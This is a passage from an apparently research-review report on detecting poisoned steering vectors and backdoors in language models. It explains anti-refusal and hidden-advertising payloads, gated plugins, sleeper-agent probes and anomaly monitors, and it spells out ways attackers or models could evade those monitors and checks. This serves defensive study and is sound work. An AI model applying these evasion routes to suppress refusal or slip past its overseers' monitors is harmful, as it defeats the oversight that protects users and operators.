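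These flags had little to do with refusal. Eleven came from variants of one request to explain to a ten-year-old how a refrigerator works. The search had replaced "refrigerator" with words such as "bartender" or "harem", and the judge flagged the mention of a child next to these words. Three more came from a text about eating, in which the search had replaced the food with a word for a person.

The 1.8% figure understates the check's usefulness. A user has to accept or reject a whole dataset, and one flagged text is a good reason to reject it if clean texts are never flagged. The 960 texts made up 24 poisoned datasets of 40 texts each. If each dataset included the refrigerator request twice, once with the advertised instruction and once without, that request's 11 flags must have come from at least six datasets. All 17 flags together can have come from at most 17 datasets. The judge therefore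 flagged at least one text in 25% to 71% of the poisoned datasets.

However, attackers can easily avoid this check by running the same judge before publishing, discarding the texts it flags and continuing the search with the others.

Comparing the two texts in each pair might work better on these datasets, because the attack edited them separately. An attacker could respond by making the same replacements in both texts. Much of the replacements' effect would then cancel out when the user subtracts the averages, but perhaps not all of it, because the instruction can change how the model processes the rest of the prompt. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested neither the comparison nor this response.

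### Projecting out the refusal direction

The user can also examine the vector itself, and apply ablation to it instead of to an activation. With r̂ as the anti-refusal direction scaled to length one, the formula becomes:

v_def = v − (v · r̂)r̂

Suppose v = (4, 3) and r̂ = (0, 1). The vector has length 5 and v · r̂ = 3, so its cosine with r̂ is 3/5 = 0.6. Subtracting 3r̂ leaves (4, 0), which no longer pushes against refusal. If the first coordinate produces the advertised trait, the subtraction doesn't weaken that trait, because the coordinate is still 4.

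This operation, called projection, closed about 82% of the average gap in attack success rate between Aidakhmetov and colleagues' poisoned and clean vectors. It lowered the rate by 9 to 51 percentage points, and three of the eight vectors ended with a rate no higher than the clean vector's. Compliance with the advertised trait changed by at most 9 points.

Projection also had little effect on clean vectors. For the seven that worked properly, it changed attack success by at most 5 points and trait compliance by at most 2. A user who doesn't know whether a vector is poisoned therefore loses little by applying projection.

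These results are close to a best case for the defender, because the defender removed the same estimate of r that the attacker had turned each vector towards. When Li and colleagues removed that estimate from untampered vectors, most of the effect on attack success remained. Projection seems much better at undoing an attack aimed at a known direction than at making an arbitrary vector safe.

An attacker could instead target one of the other refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. Suppose there are two, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the defender knows only the first. A vector of (4, 0, 3) has a cosine of 0 with the known direction, so projecting out that direction leaves the vector unchanged, including its component of 3 along the second direction. Even if the defender removes every refusal direction they know of, an attacker could still use one they missed. Aidakhmetov and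 colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

A simpler check is to reject any vector whose cosine with r exceeds a limit. To test whether an attacker could evade this check, the researchers repeated their search for the lower-case vector on Llama-3.1-8B, discarding every edit that would raise the cosine above a cap. They kept the steering strength at 2.

| Llama lower-case vector | Cosine with r | Attack success (%) |
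|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.01 | 4.3 |
| Poisoned, cap of 0.10 | at most 0.10 | 5.7 |
| Poisoned, cap of 0.30 | 0.21 | 8.3 |
| Poisoned, no cap | 0.48 | 55 |

With a cap of 0.10, the attacker regained only 3% of the gap between the clean vector and the uncapped attack. The test of the 0.30 cap is less informative, because the search stopped at a cosine of 0.21. It had reached 0.48 without a cap, so the stricter rule for accepting edits probably made the search less effective. A better search might get closer to 0.30 and do more harm. The researchers tried the caps on only one of their eight combinations of model and trait.

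The cosine also doesn't depend on the steering strength, α. The push against refusal is α‖v‖cos(v, r), so a vector of length 5 gives a push of 3 with a cosine of 0.6 and α of 1, or with a cosine of 0.1 and α of 6. Such a high strength would also exaggerate the advertised trait and might ruin the text, which limits an attacker's use of this trick. Still, it makes sense to calculate the push at the recommended strength as well as the cosine.

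None of this protects against a payload unrelated to refusal. A vector that promotes a brand can be at right angles to r and still work. In Yan and colleagues' plugin, the refusal vector is essentially r reversed, so projecting r out of both of the plugin's vectors would remove most of the promised safety function and probably leave most of the advertising. This follows from the formulas, but no one has reported testing it.

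A defender could compute a direction for a brand and remove that instead, but would first have to guess which brand. Testing the model's behaviour requires less guesswork.

### Comparing outputs with and without the vector

The basic test is to give the model the same prompts with and without the vector and compare the answers. Many users would test only the advertised trait, which a poisoned vector is designed to pass. The prompts therefore also need to include situations where a hidden payload would affect the answers.

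Harmful requests are the most important ones to test. A small test can be enough, because even the weakest poisoned vector in Aidakhmetov and colleagues' study had an attack success rate of 20%. If each request independently had a 20% chance of getting a harmful answer, a test of ten requests would miss the problem about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and a test of twenty would miss it about 1% of the time.

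Some of these requests should include common jailbreak wording, because Li and Kasneci's vectors did far more damage when combined with it. The user should also read complete answers, since a steered model can open with a refusal and then comply.

Commercial questions can reveal a hidden advertisement if they cover the right products, but a small test can easily miss a weak bias. The smallest rise in brand mentions with Yan and colleagues' plugin was for Adidas on Qwen-2.5-14B. If they asked 45 questions, mentions rose from 24 to 32. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples, a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. With 200 questions and the same rates, it would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

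The user doesn't know which brand to look for, but they could count every brand name in both sets of answers. If they compared 100 brands and followed up every change large enough that chance would produce it only 5% of the time, they should expect about five false alarms. Asking a fresh set of questions about the brands that stood out would remove most of these.

Ordinary prompts show whether the vector damages the model in general, for example by making it refuse recipe requests. They are especially useful for checking a plugin that is supposed to act only on harmful requests. If the user sets the model to always choose the most probable next token, its answer to a recipe request should be the same with and without the plugin. A difference means that the plugin is also steering harmless requests. The cause could be an error in the gate, but it is worth investigating. This comparison doesn't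 work for an ordinary Spanish vector, which is supposed to change every answer.

None of these comparisons will reveal a backdoor triggered by a secret token unless the user happens to type that token. If the token occurs in one prompt out of 100,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it.

The simplest token detectors may be quicker to find. The detector by Briglia and colleagues reacts if one particular token appears anywhere in the prompt, so one long prompt can test many tokens at once. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would fit into 100 prompts of 500 tokens each. The user could run these prompts through the suspect code and a trusted implementation with the same original weights, then look for differences in the activations that are too large to be rounding errors.

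The shortcut would mainly help with a package advertised as running the model faster, since someone who has a trusted implementation can usually just use that instead. Briglia and colleagues did not test the shortcut. An attacker could easily defeat it with a detector that requires two particular tokens in a row, because there are 2.5 billion possible triggers of that kind.

### Reviewing the code

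Reading the code could reveal a gate without guessing its trigger. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia and colleagues tested whether people notice one. They recruited 14 machine-learning practitioners: one master's student, ten doctoral students and three people from industry. Each participant received four files, a clean and a backdoored definition of both Qwen3-VL and BLIP. The malicious code made up 1 to 1.5% of each backdoored file.

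In the first phase, the 14 participants had 15 minutes to choose which version of each model they preferred and explain why. None of them knew about the backdoors or raised a security concern. Eight preferred the backdoored Qwen3-VL file, and ten preferred the backdoored BLIP file. That doesn't show that the malicious versions looked better, since 14 coin tosses give ten or more heads about 9% of the time.

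The researchers then told the participants that a backdoor might be present, described roughly how it would work and gave them another five minutes. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP. Several marked harmless code as suspicious.

With so few participants, the true detection rate for Qwen3-VL could be as high as about a third. Five minutes is also a short time for a security review. However, the task was easier than a real review in one way, because participants received only the relevant files, not a whole repository. The study shows that a quick read is unreliable, but it provides weaker evidence about a careful audit by a specialist.

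Reviewers can also use a program to compare a downloaded file with the official version line by line, which would narrow the search to whatever the publisher changed. For Qwen3-VL, that was a module of about 15 lines and four lines elsewhere. The comparison requires an official version, and an attacker could hide the malicious change among many harmless edits.

Code that uses token IDs in a middle layer can also be a sign of a backdoor. In an ordinary transformer, these layers receive activations and don't need the token IDs. In the backdoored Qwen3-VL file, one of them receives the token IDs under an innocuous name. A reviewer who traced where the token IDs go would find this even if the detector looked like normal arithmetic. Some legitimate designs, such as DeepSeek's Engram, also use tokens inside the stack, so this use needs an explanation but doesn't prove an attack.

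### An audit based on activations

Because people did so badly, Briglia and colleagues also built an automated audit. It looks for unusual activations while the model runs and doesn't read code, although their abstract says it inspects the model's "executable logic". For each input, it calculates the cosine similarity between the activations before and after every layer. A layer normally changes the activation's direction only a little, but an added steering vector can change it sharply.

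Suppose the activation is (10, 0) and the next layer normally adds (0, 1). The cosine between the old and new activations is about 0.995. If a backdoor also adds (0, 6), the new activation is (10, 7) and the cosine drops to 0.82.

The audit passes the cosines to an isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers. The forest repeatedly splits the data at random, and unusual points tend to end up alone after fewer splits. The defender trains it only on clean inputs, so they don't need to know the trigger or the payload.

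| | BLIP, retrieval | Qwen3-VL, refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs detected | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 500 of 500 (100%) |
| False alarms on clean inputs | 9.93% | 2.6% |
| Trigger ranked as the main cause | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Alarm stops when the trigger is removed | 87.8% | 98.2% |

The last two rows come from a second step that estimates which word contributed most to the alarm. This estimate can identify the trigger, and a defender who knows the trigger can easily confirm the backdoor.

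The detection rates may partly reflect the trigger words rather than the backdoor. The clean inputs did not contain the trigger, and the paper reports no test of an unmodified model on prompts that did. This matters most for BLIP, where the trigger was a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o". A word containing that letter is unusual for any model, so it could disturb the activations even without a backdoor. Running the triggered prompts through the official model would separate the two effects.

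False alarms would also be common. If one input in 10,000 contained the trigger, 100,000 inputs would include ten with the trigger, and a 2.6% false-alarm rate would produce about 2,600 false alarms. A single alarm would therefore be weak evidence of a trigger, but if the second step repeatedly identified the same word, the defender could test that word directly.

Before a vector is used, the audit can react to a trigger only if it appears in a test input, a weakness it shares with comparing outputs. It would therefore be more useful as a monitor on a running model. Anyone who steers the model deliberately would also need to recalibrate the audit, because a vector without a trojan can turn the activations too. Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could weaken the signal by spreading the push over several layers, so that no single layer shows a sharp turn.

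## Detecting hidden steering while the model runs

Someone who runs a model on their own computer can see which extra functions the software has attached to it, the activations before and after each layer, and the output text. A customer of a web service sees only the text. Access to the activations helps detect steering because a steering vector that passed the checks before loading must still change an activation to have any effect.

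### Checking hooks and recomputing layers

PyTorch, the framework that most Python steering tools use, keeps a list of the hooks on each layer, and an operator can print the list before a run. An unexplained entry is a good reason to stop, but an empty list is only weak evidence that there is no hidden steering, because a steering rule written into the model's code needs no hook.

A stronger check relies on the arithmetic of the residual stream. Wang and Shu write out a layer as two additions:

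x′ = x + (the outputs of the attention heads for x)

x″ = x′ + m(x′)

Here x is the activation that enters the layer, and m is the feed-forward network. Write F(x) for the final result, x″. The operator records the activations that enter each layer, computes F in code they trust, and subtracts the result from what enters the next layer:

d = (recorded input to the next layer) − F(x)

Let d be the activation that the next layer receives minus the activation that trusted code computes for it. In an unmodified model, d is zero apart from rounding errors. If the software adds αv between the two layers, d equals αv. For example, if trusted code turns an activation of (2, 1) into (2, 3) but the next layer receives (5, 2), then d is (3, −1). The operator then knows that something added a vector and which vector it added.

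Repeating this over many prompts also shows when the software steers. A fixed vector gives the same d every time, but a gate makes d vary between prompts. Yan and colleagues' plugin would make d switch between two values. The operator could then read the prompts on which d switched and compare each value with known refusal directions.

The check is most useful when the operator steers on purpose, because they can subtract the declared αv from d, and anything left over is undeclared. The check has to cover every step from the first layer to the output, and the recordings must not pass through the suspect code, which could falsify them. Checking every input roughly doubles the computation, so a busy service would check only a sample and might miss a rare trigger.

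Recomputation does not detect a shift that comes from edited weights if the operator loads those same weights into the trusted code. With the edited matrix W + Δ, F already includes the extra term Δk, so d is zero. Loading the official weights instead would show a difference, but comparing the two sets of weights directly is simpler. Recomputation also misses a poisoned Spanish vector, because d is exactly the vector the user agreed to add.

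When Wang and Shu introduced trojan steering vectors, they proposed two defences but tested neither. One is a check that a deployed model comes with no additional files, which would find an added vector file but not a change to the weights. The other is a mechanism inside the model that makes its output meaningless if anything outside the model adds to the residual stream. They don't explain how to build this mechanism, and it would be difficult because the model's own layers also work by adding to the stream. It would also disable legitimate steering. Yan and colleagues' Scrubbing would act on activations too, but it has no published algorithm to assess.

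### Monitors for unusual activations

Statistical monitors don't need a trusted copy of the code, and they can react to backdoors in the weights. The operator records activations on inputs they trust, then measures how far each new activation is from the recorded ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) points out that this approach makes no assumption about how the odd behaviour arises, whereas backdoor detectors typically look for rare codewords or patterns in the input.

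The length of an activation is the crudest thing to monitor. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the average trusted activation, and the matrix Σ describes how much trusted activations vary in each direction. The distance measures a shift relative to the normal variation in the same direction. Suppose activations have standard deviations of 10 and 1 along two uncorrelated axes. A shift of 5 is half a standard deviation along the first axis, which is well within normal variation, but five along the second.

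The same formula applies to steering. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, derive how easily the best possible detector could spot a known vector if activations followed a Gaussian distribution. The answer depends on

α√(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

which is the Mahalanobis length of the added vector. Two vectors of equal length can therefore differ greatly in how visible they are.

Anti-refusal vectors may be among the harder ones to detect. Activations for harmful and harmless requests differ a lot along the refusal direction, so a monitor fitted to both kinds would score movement along it as normal. A monitor fitted only to harmless requests might do worse. Xiong and colleagues found that steering moves harmful prompts towards harmless ones, which could make a steered harmful prompt look less unusual than an unsteered one. These predictions about monitors come from the formula, not from measurements.

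If the software adds a vector on every input, the operator can look for it by averaging activations over many inputs and comparing the result with the average of trusted activations. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations is too small to detect in a single activation. But the average of 1,000 independent activations has a standard error of only about 0.03 standard deviations, so the shift is more than six standard errors. This works only if the operator recorded the trusted activations with the vector off and the new inputs resemble the old ones.

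The most informative recent test on language models used backdoors introduced by training. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) fine-tuned models to reply with a fixed hostile sentence when a trigger was present. The trigger was either a tag in the prompt (the simple version) or a short biography from which the model could infer that the user was a software engineer (the contextual version). They also tested a backdoor designed to evade activation monitors.

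The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a monitor ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce normal activations but reproduces unusual ones badly. TED uses topological features of the activations.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Autoencoder | TED | Functional attribution |
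|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma-2-2B | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Contextual | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Designed to evade | 0.660 | 0.365 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

All three activation monitors did well when the trigger was a fixed tag, but two of them performed close to chance when the trigger was the user's profession. In the last row, the autoencoder scored well below 0.5, which means it generally rated triggered inputs as more normal than clean ones.

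The false-alarm rate depends on where the operator sets the threshold, so it can't be read from an AUROC alone. Keenan and colleagues suggest, for example, a threshold that 5% of trusted inputs exceed. If the scores of clean and triggered inputs were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.943 would catch about 72% of triggered inputs at that threshold. A detector with an AUROC of 0.554 would catch about 7%, hardly more than the roughly 5% of clean inputs it would flag by mistake.

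The method in the last column makes many small random changes to the weights and records how the model's loss on each input responds, rather than reading activations. The loss on clean inputs tends to rise and fall with the loss on trusted examples, presumably because they use the same parts of the model. This correlation is weaker for triggered inputs. The method takes many passes through the model, plus gradients, so Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation monitor that needs less compute, then using this method only on the inputs the monitor flags.

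They say the method works because a stealthy backdoor has to use directions in weight space that barely affect normal predictions. A plugin's vector isn't in the weights, so this explanation doesn't apply to steering, and the method might not either.

Adaptive attackers have evaded monitors that read activations, so a quiet monitor is not proof of a clean model.

The main evidence on detecting steering itself is still Briglia and colleagues' audit of direction changes between layers, which caught over 90% of triggered inputs. Those vectors had to force large changes in behavior, such as refusing a harmless question. A vector that only affects responses to borderline requests would change the direction of the activations less.

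### Probes

A defender who knows roughly what to look for can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. A linear probe computes h · u for some direction u and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents, models that misbehave when the prompt gives a particular year. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, the probes could detect the backdoor even though the examples used to fit them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the trigger moves the activations so far that those with and without it stay separate when projected onto many different directions.

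A probe that catches a trained backdoor could still miss a gated steering vector. At the layer where the software adds the vector, it shifts the activations by αv, and the probe measures only the part of that shift along its own direction u, which is α(v · u). In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, a direction unrelated to v is typically almost at right angles to it, so the probe would register under 2% of the shift's length. Later layers transform the shift and may spread it over more directions, but the probe could still miss it.

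A defender who has examples of the trigger can also train probes on them. *Lazare, veni foras* trained logistic regression classifiers on last-layer activations from three backdoored agents. They distinguished contexts containing the trigger from those without it with over 96% accuracy, whether the trigger was in the user's request or appeared later, while the agent was working.

Three things limit what this result means for defence. The classifiers need labelled examples of the trigger, and anyone who has those has already found the backdoor. In a control, classifiers predicted better than chance which agent runs would contain the later kind of trigger before it had appeared, so other differences between the two sets of runs may have helped them. A classifier might also recognise an unusual phrase in a clean model, because the model represents the text it reads.

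Attention is another possible signal. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, examines a poisoned Llama-2-7B that refuses to help rob a bank unless the prompt ends with the trigger. The words of the answer attended strongly to the trigger when it was present. But the analysis used only one request, and the model also attended strongly to ordinary punctuation and formatting. Part of the high attention measured on the trigger came from adding up the values for its seven tokens.

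A more general probe could raise an alarm when a model's harm signal is high but its refusal signal is low, since Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harm and refusal separately. That combination should appear whenever something, such as a vector, a plugin or an edited weight, suppresses refusal without hiding the harm. It would also appear during many ordinary jailbreaks, which the operator would probably want to detect anyway. The probe would not catch a hidden advertisement, and the attack studies have not tested it.

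### Asking the model whether something is steering it

Some language models can report that someone has added a vector to their activations. Lindsey (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials, Lindsey added a vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry", computed by taking the model's activations when asked about that word and subtracting the average for other words.

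A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, claimed to detect an injection before mentioning the injected concept, and named that concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one, although the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

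The model did much worse without the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Its answers suggested that it had detected the concept in only 2 of the 50 trials with an injection. Random vectors were also harder to detect than concept vectors. Even when scaled to the length of a concept vector at four times the usual strength, they produced successes in only 9 of 100 trials.

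Open models give similar results. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Counting only coherent answers, Qwen detected 3.6% to 53.9% of injections and Llama 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on the layer. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

The models were much worse at naming what had been injected. At its best layer, Qwen named the right concept in 13.9% of trials, and about three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd without reliable access to what it is.

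That is a serious limitation for anyone checking a downloaded vector. A user who has loaded a Spanish vector already knows that something is steering the model. They need to find out whether the vector also weakens refusal, which they can't learn from a correct "yes" about whether steering is present.

Some of the yes answers also don't reflect detection. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests with a strong vector at one layer, Qwen answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked about real injections at that layer, so steering does more than make the model likely to agree, but the raw detection rates overstate its ability to detect injections.

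A model's activations may also contain evidence of an injection that its answer doesn't reflect. In trials where the models answered no, Lederman and Mahowald converted middle-layer activations into word probabilities. The odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but later layers lowered them again. These odds might therefore detect injections better than the model's answer does. *Latent Introspection* (2026) avoids another source of error by injecting a concept earlier in the conversation and switching the steering off before the model writes anything, so the model cannot infer the injection from its own steered text.

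*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the suppression inside Gemma3-27B. Some features respond to an injected vector soon after it enters and inhibit later features that would otherwise produce the default answer, "No". Ablating the refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The paper suggests that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having internal states.

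A vector that suppresses refusal might therefore make the model more willing to report that something is steering it. But adding an anti-refusal vector is not the same as ablating the refusal direction, and the experiment injected ordinary concepts, not attacks.

### Training models to detect steering

Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open models to report injected vectors, training on 500 concepts and testing on 121 others. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% of the concepts. The weakest, Llama-3-8B, detected 43.3%. None of the models gave a false alarm in the main test, but Gemma-2-9B had a false-alarm rate of 4 to 6% in a separate test that varied the token at which the vector entered.

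The trained models recognise a particular family of vectors. For Gemma, Rivera and Africa computed vectors for the same concepts in other ways and scaled them all to the same length:

| How the vector was computed | Cosine with the training kind | Detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (as in training) | 1.00 | 89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91 |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 1 |
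| Random direction | 0.00 | 0 |

The 1% matters because hobbyists often make control vectors this way. The 0% for random directions is partly by design, since the models were trained not to report random noise. But Korznikov and colleagues showed that random vectors can also stop a model from refusing harmful requests, so a detector that misses them leaves a dangerous kind of steering undetected.

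The training also had severe side effects. Gemma's score on MMLU fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on the mathematics test GSM8K fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. All five models tested for resistance became easier to steer towards wrong answers, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%. When Rivera and Africa added a vector for compliance, the trained model complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original. They did not measure whether the model reported the vector in that test.

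Deploying such a model would therefore make little sense. A defender could instead test each downloaded vector on the trained copy and use the original model for real work. This might fail if the training changed the copy's activations too much for the vector to have its usual effect.

### What a model's report is evidence of

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that these reports reflect any monitoring of internal states. In Lindsey's design, every trial is either normal or steered, so "someone changed my activations" and "something is odd" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged.

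Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they often reported manipulated prompts as injections. When Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". The researchers conclude that this kind of success doesn't demonstrate introspection, but not that models lack it.

A defender can ignore most of that debate. Singh and colleagues point out that a rule that prints a warning whenever an activation vector is too long could detect interventions reliably without any introspection. That would be enough for a defender, but false alarms are a practical problem. The near-zero rates come from controls with ordinary prompts, and the stranger prompts that real users write may cause more false alarms.

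Asking the model about injected thoughts would also fail if a gate kept the steering off at that moment. A plugin that steers only on shopping questions would not add its brand vector when someone asks this. The operator would have to ask during a steered conversation, and would need to suspect the trigger already.

### Which attacks the detectors have faced

The table compares what recomputing layers should reveal, based on the equations, with the detectors researchers have tried on running models.

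| Attack | Would recomputing layers reveal it? | Detectors tried at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | Yes, unless the user added it knowingly | Models' own reports, but with vectors for harmless concepts |
| Poisoned examples | No, the shift equals the declared vector | None |
| Gated plugin | Yes, while it adds an undeclared vector | None |
| Rule in model code | Yes, when the trigger is present | Briglia and colleagues' audit |
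| SteerEdit | No | Filters and reminders applied to the prompt, but no activation monitor |
| Other backdoors in the weights | No | Statistical monitors, functional attribution, probes |

Most of the tests are in the last row, and their results may make the detectors look better than they are. The backdoors in Keenan and colleagues' experiments forced the model to write a hostile sentence unrelated to the prompt, which is an abrupt change. An answer that recommends a brand of shoe to someone who asked about shoes is much closer to what the model would have written anyway, so it may change the activations less.
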